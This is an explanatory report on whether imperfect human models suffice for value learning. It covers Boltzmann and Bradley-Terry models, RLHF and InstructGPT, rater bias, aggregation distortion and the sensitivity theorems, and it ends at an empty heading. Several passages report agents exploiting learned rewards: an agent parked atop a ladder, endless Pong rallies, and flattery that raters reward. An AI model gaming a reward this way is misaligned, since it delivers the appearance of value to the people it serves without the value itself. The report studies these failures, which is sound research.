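# Whether approximate human models are good enough for practical value learning

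## What a human model is and why it is never exact

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to have a machine work out what people want from their behavior, so that nobody has to write the goal down in advance. The evidence may be a choice between two answers, a rating, a demonstration, a correction or an attempt to switch the machine off. Writing the goal down works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. Van Roy (2025) argues in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that it is difficult and perhaps impossible for more complex tasks.

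A machine cannot observe people's wants directly. To infer them from behaviour, it needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a person with given wants would act, choose or rate. Every human model in use is wrong to some degree, and researchers disagree about how much the error matters.

### From a choice to a want

Suppose a person asks a chatbot a medical question and reads two answers. Answer A is correct but hesitant, and answer B is wrong but confident. The person picks A. They may want accuracy, but they may also like a modest tone, prefer the shorter answer, or have clicked the first one because they were tired after hours of choosing. Each explanation combines something the person wants with an account of how wants lead to clicks. The click is consistent with all of them, so we can favour one only by assuming something about the person.

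A reward function scores outcomes or actions numerically to represent what a person wants. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A person's habits of choosing form a policy, as does a chatbot's behaviour. The human model connects the reward function to the policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls it a behavioural model and defines it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner works backwards: it observes the policy and looks for a reward function that would have produced it.

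The commonest choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, on which better options are exponentially more likely. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, a person with reward function r picks option c from a set C with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number β measures how rational the person is. Suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the person picks the best option about 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. At β = 3, the person picks the best option about 95% of the time, and at β = 0 the person picks at random, with equal chances for all three.

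With only two options, and β set to 1, the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the reward for A is one unit higher than the reward for B, the person picks A 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as rewards of 2 and 1. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human data, is still based on this formula.

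Inference is then ordinary probability. Suppose the machine gives even odds to two hypotheses about the person with the medical question. Either accuracy matters most to them and A is worth one unit more, or confidence matters most and B is worth one unit more. One pick of A multiplies the odds for accuracy by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 73%. Three such picks raise it to 95%. Jeon and colleagues extend this arithmetic to behaviour that hardly looks like a choice. Switching a robot off, for example, is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. This extension requires the learner to guess which options the person was choosing among, because a demonstration doesn't show them.

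### Misspecification and realizability

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* defines a statistical model as well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if none does. In value learning, misspecification means that the learner does not consider the process that actually turned a person's wants into clicks. *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, an online notebook on statistics, says there is very rarely good reason to believe a model is well-specified. In the 2023 talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who has spent years building human models for robots, said of the Boltzmann formula's noisy rationality: "This is completely wrong. It can be useful, but nonetheless, it's wrong."

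*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. No reward function can represent this cycle, since r(A) would have to be larger than itself. People also disagree with one another. If half of a group nearly always picks A and the other half nearly always picks B, the pooled choices are evenly split, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives both answers the same reward, as if everyone were indifferent. Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not reveal the two groups. The paper reports that a learner needs rankings of at least three answers to do that.

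Bayesians call the missing condition realizability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines it as the assumption that the learner's prior, the beliefs it starts with, gives the true environment at least some probability. Bayesian learning only shifts probability among hypotheses already in the prior, so a true hypothesis that starts with zero probability never gains any.

A model with room for cycles and factions would repair the faults above, but it still would not be exact, because what a person picks also depends on memory, mood, fatigue and much else. Representing all of that would take a model about as detailed as the person. Demski and Garrabrant add that a learner that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold it in full detail. Since the world contains the learner, an exact model of the world would have to contain a full model of the learner itself.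 The same problem arises in modeling people who use a machine, because they react to what it does, so an exact model of them would require the machine to model itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how this defeats even AIXI, an idealized learner that considers every computable environment, because an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside that class. The argument is strict for the world as a whole but looser for a single person, who is a small part of it and is probably hard to model exactly mainly because of sheer complexity.

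Demski and Garrabrant explain that even without realizability, a Bayesian learner predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis it holds. However long it runs, its total extra loss is at most the natural logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. For a hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand, the limit is about 7. No such bound covers latent variables, the unobserved quantities behind the data, such as a person's reward function.

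### Noise and systematic error

People sometimes pick the worse answer because their attention wanders, and these mistakes have no consistent direction. The standard Boltzmann-rational model accounts for this random noise. It does not account for systematic error, which occurs when people share a weakness that pulls them towards the same kind of wrong answer.

More data reduces the error that noise causes. If A is worth one unit more than B, and people differ from perfect choosers only by Boltzmann noise, they pick A 73% of the time. A hundred comparisons estimate that figure to within about 4 percentage points and ten thousand to within about half a point, so the inferred difference approaches the true one. Now suppose the same people also favor options that sound confident, an example that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also uses. If B's confident tone adds 1.5 units to its appeal and nothing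 to its worth, people choose as if B were better by half a unit and pick it 62% of the time. Ten thousand comparisons would make the machine more confident in this error instead of correcting it.

Pooling judgments from many people helps if their biases differ in direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that biases with a common cause, such as working conditions that distress many raters at once, can remain after pooling and enter the learned reward. The paper's parameter values are illustrative rather than measured, so it shows how the error can arise but not how large it is.

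Treating a systematic bias as noise can also badly mislead a learner about one person. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper, cares about it, and starts on the last day. They first model her as rational apart from noise. A rational Alice would write the paper on day one or never, so after six days of watching her relax, the learner is very confident that she does not care. When she does finish, it attributes her behavior to heavy noise and returns roughly to its initial beliefs. Their second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give present costs and rewards too much weight. With that model, the learner never becomes confident that Alice does not care.

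Some wrong assumptions are harmless. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the reward appear only as a product, so a learner that assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 2 infers rewards that are all twice their true size, but the order of the options does not change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that misjudging only how random a person is amounts to rescaling the reward.

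### Three standards for "good enough"

Authors who disagree about approximate human models are sometimes measuring different things. The most modest standard is that the model predicts behaviour well. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error by KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another. For a true distribution P and a model Q it is

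$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

and it is zero only when the two agree. If a person picks A 80% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is about 0.013. If the model predicts 99%, it is about 0.43, because the formula punishes a model heavily for nearly ruling out something the person often does.

A second standard requires the inferred reward to be close to the true one. A third requires low regret, which is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy chosen using the inferred reward.

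A model can predict people's choices well and still lead to high regret, as answers A and B show. A is worth one unit more, but people pick B 62% of the time because of their weakness for confidence. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to plenty of these choices gives B a reward half a unit above A's and predicts B 62% of the time. The KL divergence is zero, so no model could predict better. A machine that acts on this reward gives everyone answer B and loses the full unit every time, the worst result possible with these two options. People choosing for themselves lose only 0.62 units on average, because they still pick A 38% of the time, and a machine that copied them would do no worse. Paul Christiano sees a central difficulty of goal inference here, in trying to find a better policy than the one the machine is learning from.

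Errors in a human model are harder to notice when the person is working toward a long-term goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time, while one that models the goal correctly but gets a few details of the plan wrong may score lower. Steinhardt and Evans consider it a reasonable but not decisive objection that real behaviour is richer, and that the way a person studies would show that they are studying for something. They note that in language modelling, simple models that ignored grammatical structure had out-predicted models built around it.

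*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) suggests that prediction is necessary for inferring rewards, because nobody can infer the correct reward from behaviour using a human model that cannot explain that behaviour even when researchers already know the reward. This seems right if taken literally, but any stronger reading fails for the person whose β the learner misjudged. The model mispredicts that person's behaviour at the known reward and still ranks every option correctly.

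Closeness of rewards is also an unreliable standard. Skalse and Abate show that the usual numerical distance between two reward functions can be very large when they rank all policies alike and very small when they rank them in opposite orders. For example, if one function gives two options rewards of 0.01 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.01, the functions are numerically close but lead to opposite choices. In a single choice, regret is at most twice the largest error in any option's score, but small errors can do more damage over a long sequence of actions.

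Van Roy has an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, collects a large reward at the goal and returns to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 100, the wait lasts about 1,000 steps, and the learned reward is right except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 because people like to see the agent get near the goal. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.1 per step under either reward. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step under the learned reward, so the agent stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step. An error of 6 points on a scale that runs to 100 therefore produces the worst possible policy.

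Van Roy recounts a similar result from an experiment in which people compared clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to get to a key. In the human model, people score a clip only on what happens within it. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy thinks this happened because people also gave credit for progress towards the key.

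Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters rather than regret, because a learned reward may guide action in environments that nobody has specified, and some of those environments would magnify any small disagreement between the learned and true rewards. Skalse and Abate use a distance designed to be small only when optimizing the learned reward would be safe. The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they measure distance differently.

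Practical tests show the same gap between predicting and acting. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, strongly predicts results when a system drafts several answers and the reward model selects one. Accuracy is a poorer guide when developers train a system on the reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily yield stronger language models.

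### What the two sides have to explain

Hong and colleagues ask whether reward inference needs a perfect human model to succeed. They write that if small errors in the model can cause catastrophic errors in the inferred reward, the whole framework of reward learning seems ill-fated, because perfect models will never exist. But an imperfect model is something to build on if better models reliably lead to more accurate rewards. Their answer is hopeful, but it depends on assumptions that they call reasonable and that Dragan concedes are probably not quite true of people. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Some researchers would rather settle for narrow value learning, in which a system learns only the local goals a person is acting on now.

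Optimists can point to practical successes, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains a system to score highly on it. They still have to explain what keeps real people's mistakes from being the damaging kind, and whether it will keep doing so as systems optimize harder and come to know more than the people judging them. Pessimists have to explain why such a crude human model has worked as well as it has, and show that people actually err in the ways the alarming theorems require.

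## The case from RLHF that crude human models are enough

RLHF trains working systems with the Bradley-Terry model, which nobody believes is true of people. The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a family of language models from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI made it from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next word of internet text.

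### The procedure and where the human model enters

About 40 contractors wrote answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers, which gave the base policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the system's own answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

The next step fits the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to answer y to prompt x. For each comparison, let y₁ be the answer the contractor preferred and y₂ the other. Training lowers the average of

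$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the contractor made. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one unit higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one unit lower. Training moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the last step the system answers some 31,000 prompts with no human involved, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal for a policy π as

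$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where τ sets the price of moving away from the base policy. Without this KL penalty, they explain, the system may drift far from the base policy and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

RLHF uses a human model only when fitting the reward model, where one Bradley-Terry formula with one set of scores represents every rater. The rule that connects those scores to raters' choices is crude, but the reward function itself is far more expressive. InstructGPT's reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer had been replaced by one that outputs a number, so it could represent very subtle preferences.

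### What the early experiments found

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and said which was better. Christiano and colleagues modeled these choices as comparisons of the total reward in each clip. They made one correction to the standard formula, assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. If one clip's total reward is 5 units higher, the standard formula gives a 99.3% chance that the person picks it, and the corrected formula gives a 94.4% chance.

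On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal on most of the seven Atari games, but on Qbert the agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

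Christiano and colleagues also repeated the training with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task, where they were clearly more useful. Imperfect human choices therefore increased the number of comparisons needed by at most a factor of about two. The evidence is limited, since each result with human feedback on the robot tasks comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of those tasks.

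InstructGPT applied the method to open-ended language. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

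Part of this gain came from imitating the demonstrations, which improved GPT-3 substantially without a model of human choice. Only the next step, training on comparisons, is evidence about the Bradley-Terry model, and raters preferred its results to those of imitation alone.

### How much current systems still depend on human comparisons

Developers now have other sources of reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. A language model can compare answers in place of a person, sometimes by following written principles. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that most tasks have no rule-based reward like those in mathematics and coding, and so need reward models learned from data. Their examples of what is hard to write down as a reward include helpfulness, harmlessness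 and the quality of a summary.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues still present human comparisons as the standard basis for aligning language models, and treat AI feedback and checkable rewards as extensions. They also describe direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but trains a system on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. These surveys show that human comparisons remain in use, but not what share of a deployed chatbot's training depends on them.

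How much a system's success proves about crude human models depends on the mixture of training signals. If a system became good at programming because its code had to pass tests, its skill is little evidence either way. AI feedback is harder to classify. The AI judge learned what people value from human text and often from human ratings, so it may make the same errors as a human rater.

### Why a crude model might be enough

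There are several arguments for optimism, and the early experiments provide some evidence for each. One is that judging is easier than doing. People can easily recognize a backflip, even though nobody could have demonstrated one by controlling the joints of a one-legged robot. Liu and colleagues make the same point about text, where comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. This advantage disappears when people can't tell what they are looking at, as happened with Qbert. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, so InstructGPT's record mostly covers work that its raters could judge and provides little evidence about systems that know more than their raters do.

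Optimists also expect raters' random mistakes to average out, which happens unless the raters are biased in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that averaging doesn't remove such a shared bias, even when the raters' errors are otherwise independent.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That would happen if they all had the same preferences and each picked the better answer 84% of the time, assuming every pair is equally hard. It would also happen if nobody made mistakes but 84% of raters preferred one answer and 16% the other. More data would remove the error only in the first case, because the raters in the second made none. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, and the training data contain little other evidence that could, because most comparisons have a label from only one contractor.

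InstructGPT also seems to have learned a systematic error. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions partly caused this, because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. If so, hiring more raters under the same instructions would not have removed the error.

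A third reason is that a pretrained language model already contains a lot of information about people, so the comparisons only have to bring out the relevant part. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Tuning the largest InstructGPT also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.

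This is probably the best explanation of why language models need so few comparisons, but it can't be the full explanation, because the 2017 agents learned from comparisons without any such knowledge. Having knowledge of people also doesn't guarantee that training will use it well. A model that has learned what people value has also learned what impresses them, and the comparisons determine which of the two it is trained to produce. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, offering theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

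The KL penalty is supposed to keep the system near the kinds of answers that people compared. The policy that maximizes the objective above multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base policy gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 units higher than the other answers, which all score the same. With τ = 1, the bad answer appears about once in 6,700 times. With τ = 0.25, it appears 99.8% of the time. The penalty therefore protects against the reward model's errors only while they are small compared with τ.

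A higher τ also has drawbacks. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) note in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that staying close to the base policy suppresses useful improvements. They add that optimization changes which answers the system gives, so the reward model has to extrapolate. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to restore some reading skills that InstructGPT had lost, the reward fell considerably and the skills never fully returned. Mixing in pretraining text during fine-tuning worked better.

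The last support is that developers can see failures and correct them, as in that repair. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people could judge the strange new behaviour as it appeared.

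However, people can correct a failure only if they recognize it. An endless rally is easy to spot, but flattery is much harder to catch, because raters may reward it and a system optimized too hard can keep gaining reward while its true value falls.

### Raters as both teachers and examiners

InstructGPT's main results come from ratings by the same sort of people who trained it. This is a serious weakness if those people make systematic errors. In the previous section's medical example, raters chose the confident but wrong answer 62% of the time. A system that always gave that answer would beat an accurate system in 62% of comparisons, and its developers would record the result as a success.

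Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. In another test, reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters in the training data. Both results show that the system learned more than the quirks of particular raters. They don't rule out an error that nearly everyone shares, and the new raters were hired through the same companies as the original group.

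Results on less subjective measures are mixed. The halving of invented facts is reassuring because tone has less influence when an answer is checked against a supplied text, although people still did the checking. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, as measured by an automatic classifier. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

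The 2017 experiments avoid the problem because their robot tasks and games had true rewards that neither the agents nor the raters controlled. They are the cleanest evidence that a wrong human model can lead to good behaviour. But their tasks are also the simplest in the record, and nobody has a true reward for open-ended conversation.

### One reward for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even though people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats these differences as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity and mood, and the instructions for a particular batch of data.

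One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This can differ from ranking them by average benefit. Suppose 80% of students lose 0.1 units from reading about the grant and 20% gain 5. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.92 units on average. But if all students pick the answer they like better, the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons, and the chatbot leaves it out.

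Noise can help here, because how consistently people choose an answer reveals how strongly they feel about it. If each student chooses with Bradley-Terry noise, those who barely mind the grant information pick it 47.5% of the time, while those who need it pick it 99.3% of the time. The information then wins 58% of all comparisons, and the chatbot keeps it. This signal is limited, however, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. If the majority loses 1 unit and the minority gains 10, the average benefit rises to 1.2 units, but the information wins only 42% of comparisons and the chatbot drops it again.

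Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. They assume that every individual follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the only mistake is to fit one model to everybody. Distortion, in their sense, is the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit that the trained policy does achieve, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With benefits scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

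$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

where β again measures how consistently people choose. At β = 5, where a person picks the best option over the worst 99.3% of the time, the limit is about 2.5. In the worst population, then, even the best method delivers only about 40% of the benefit that was possible.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a restriction on KL divergence, its distortion is at least roughly β and at most on the order of β². With the restriction, distortion can grow exponentially in β, and if the compared answers are not drawn independently, β places no limit on it. The restriction, which guards against a bad reward model, thus weakens the guarantee for a divided population. This is probably because an unrestricted policy depends only on which answer ranks first, whereas a restricted one also depends on the sizes of the pooled scores, which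 determine how much probability moves. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in a majority of comparisons, keeps distortion near β/2 with or without the restriction.

These are worst cases, and real raters may be much less divided. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers, which could have made the group artificially uniform. But the separate raters, who took no screening test, agreed with one another even more often, 77% of the time. The wider public would probably agree less. Ouyang and colleagues say that no system can be aligned with everyone's preferences at once, and they suggest models that different groups could adjust.

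The more practical reply is that a learner can be made to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels to show which. The predicted range widened where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide range then made the model much less likely to favour answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its rules. An optimist would hope to proceed in roughly this way, keeping the Bradley-Terry idea and repairing one of its faults.

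### What people express when they compare

The human model could also be wrong about what a comparison means. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward within each clip. If a delivery robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, a clip of it taking two steps towards the destination and a clip of it taking two steps away both total −2. On this assumption people should be indifferent between the clips, but almost everyone would prefer the first.

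In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) propose that people compare clips by how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall regret, a term this report uses elsewhere for the loss from following a learned reward. The robot that walks away has a regret of 4, because it wasted two steps and needs two more to return, while the other robot has a regret of 0. They found that this model predicted human comparisons better than summed reward did, and that reward functions learned with it performed better.

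The follow-up paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people compare behavior by regret but the learner assumes they compare it by summed reward. The learner recovers a score for how far each action falls short of the best one, and treats it as the reward. If it learns that score exactly, the mistake does no harm in the original environment. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximizes the total always takes the best action. In a new environment the same scores can favor bad actions, because a step that used to lead towards the destination may now lead into a wall.

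Christiano and colleagues even found that people's attention to progress can help. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns any reward. Human raters gave credit for getting closer to passing, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the true reward by a standard method. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiment, what looks like the same habit left an agent standing at the top of a ladder. This error in the human model seems to help or hurt depending on whether the agent can collect the credit for progress without finishing the task.

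The two models of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer. The regret of an answer is the best available score minus its own score, so the difference in regret between two answers is the difference in their scores with the sign reversed. The distinction matters when a system takes many steps and people judge only part of the work.

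## How an error in the human model changes the inferred reward

Suppose a person can have 10 units of reward now or V units in ten steps' time, and takes the 10. The upper bound this choice puts on V depends on how steeply the person discounts the future. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, V units in ten steps' time are worth about 0.107V to them now, so the choice implies that V is below about 93. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 would infer from the same choice that V is below about 16.7. If V is 50, the learner has ruled out the true value, and seeing the person make the same choice again will only reinforce the mistake.

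Now suppose the person's true factor is 0.94. The correct conclusion is that V is below about 18.6, so the learner's bound of 16.7 is only slightly off. In this example, a large error in the human model makes the inferred reward badly wrong, while a small error changes it little. Theorists disagree mainly about whether this holds in general.

### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and ask how far the inferred θ can be from the true one when the human model is nearly right. They measure the model's error by KL divergence. Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, and to any set of recorded actions. It shows that, however small a limit is set on the divergence, there is a possible person whose divergence from the model is within that limit but for whom the squared error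 in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs a person whose behavior the model gets badly wrong only in a tiny range of actions. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But the person's θ is near 0, and they also have a strong attraction to a tiny region around 1 that the model doesn't account for. If that region is a trillionth wide and the person is a billion times more likely to choose from it than the model predicts, they still do so less than once in a thousand choices. The KL divergence therefore stays below 0.02, even though the learner's estimate of θ is at the wrong end of the range.

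Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice. The bias has to sit exactly on the actions that the learner happened to record, and the person would hardly ever produce such a record. Their second theorem therefore averages over the records that a person might produce. Write π* for the person's behaviour, π̂ for the model's prediction of it, θ* for the true reward and θ̂ for the inferred one. Then

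$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The average on the right is over the situations s that the person encounters, so the model can be badly wrong about situations that never arise without affecting the bound. Because the bound is on the squared error, reducing the KL divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the maximum error guaranteed by the bound by only a factor of 10.

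The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, so it can have only one peak. With unlimited data, the model at the true reward fits the person's choices worse than a perfect predictor would, by an amount equal to the KL divergence. The inferred reward gives the model its best fit, but this can't be better than a perfect predictor's. The fit at the true reward is therefore worse than at the inferred reward by at most the KL divergence. If the two rewards are a distance d apart, the downward bend means the fit at the true reward is worse by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 is at most the KL divergence, which is the theorem.

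This bound is weaker when c is smaller. In the Bradley-Terry model, with θ as the difference in reward between A and B, the bend at any point equals the probability of picking A times the probability of picking B. If the difference never exceeds 1 in either direction, c is about 0.2, and the squared error is at most about 10 times the KL divergence. If the difference can reach 5, c falls to about 0.007 and the multiplier rises to about 300. People with strong preferences choose almost the same way whether the difference is 4 or 5, so it is hard to infer its size from their choices.

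In the earlier medical example, the error stays within the theorem's bound, but the machine still recommends the wrong answer. At the true reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people pick the accurate answer 73% of the time, but they actually pick it 38% of the time because they favor confident answers. The KL divergence is about 0.27, so with c at 0.2 the squared error can be at most about 2.8. The actual squared error is 2.25, the square of the 1.5 units that this bias adds to the wrong answer's appeal.

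The developers also could not have worked out this bound in advance, because it depends on the model's error at the true reward, which they don't know. The model fits the choices perfectly at the inferred reward, but that doesn't indicate how large the bound is.

Hong and colleagues argue that strong log-concavity should often hold for people. It requires that an action which has become less attractive as θ rises does not become attractive again as θ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has got better. But they also give a simple navigation task that violates this condition. The value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner that sees the person go up could explain it by either a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in the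 human model could change which one it infers. Such cases arise easily in planning because the same first step can lead to different goals.

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the bias. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the model's is γ̂, with |A| possible actions and rewards no larger than R, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R}{(1-\hat\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\hat\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

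A similar bound holds for people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions. A bound proportional to the model's error can still be large, however. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.94 and 0.95, the formula allows a KL divergence of about 27, which guarantees almost nothing. To lower that limit to 0.01, the model's discount factor would have to be correct to within about four millionths. The real divergence is usually far smaller than the formula allows, so the experiments give more reason for optimism than these bounds do.

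### What the experiments tested

Hong and colleagues used three small grid worlds in which a simulated person tries to reach a goal. The grids contain lava squares, which trap the person and give no reward, and a waypoint that gives a reward of 1. Moves go wrong 30% of the time. The learner is given everything about the reward function except the reward for reaching the goal. The true value is 3, and the learner selects from 64 values between 1 and 4.

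The simulated people had one of two biases. Some underestimated how often moves go astray, so they headed for the goal even when the safe waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. The learner assumed that people had neither bias. In both cases the error in the inferred value rose with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally, and no small divergence produced a large error.

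The results were similar in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged the engines' effect, and others had not finished learning the game.

In the most relevant test, ten real people played the game, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled behaviour. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of near-perfect play, and Hong and colleagues then mixed in increasing amounts of the imitation policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model became more like the real players.

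This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The model improved because the researchers mixed in the correct one, whereas someone building a human model has to guess how to improve it, and fixing one bias may expose another. The unknown reward in every experiment was also a single number within a known range, so the learner could misjudge how much the person valued the goal but couldn't conclude that the person liked lava.

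### When a small error has no limit

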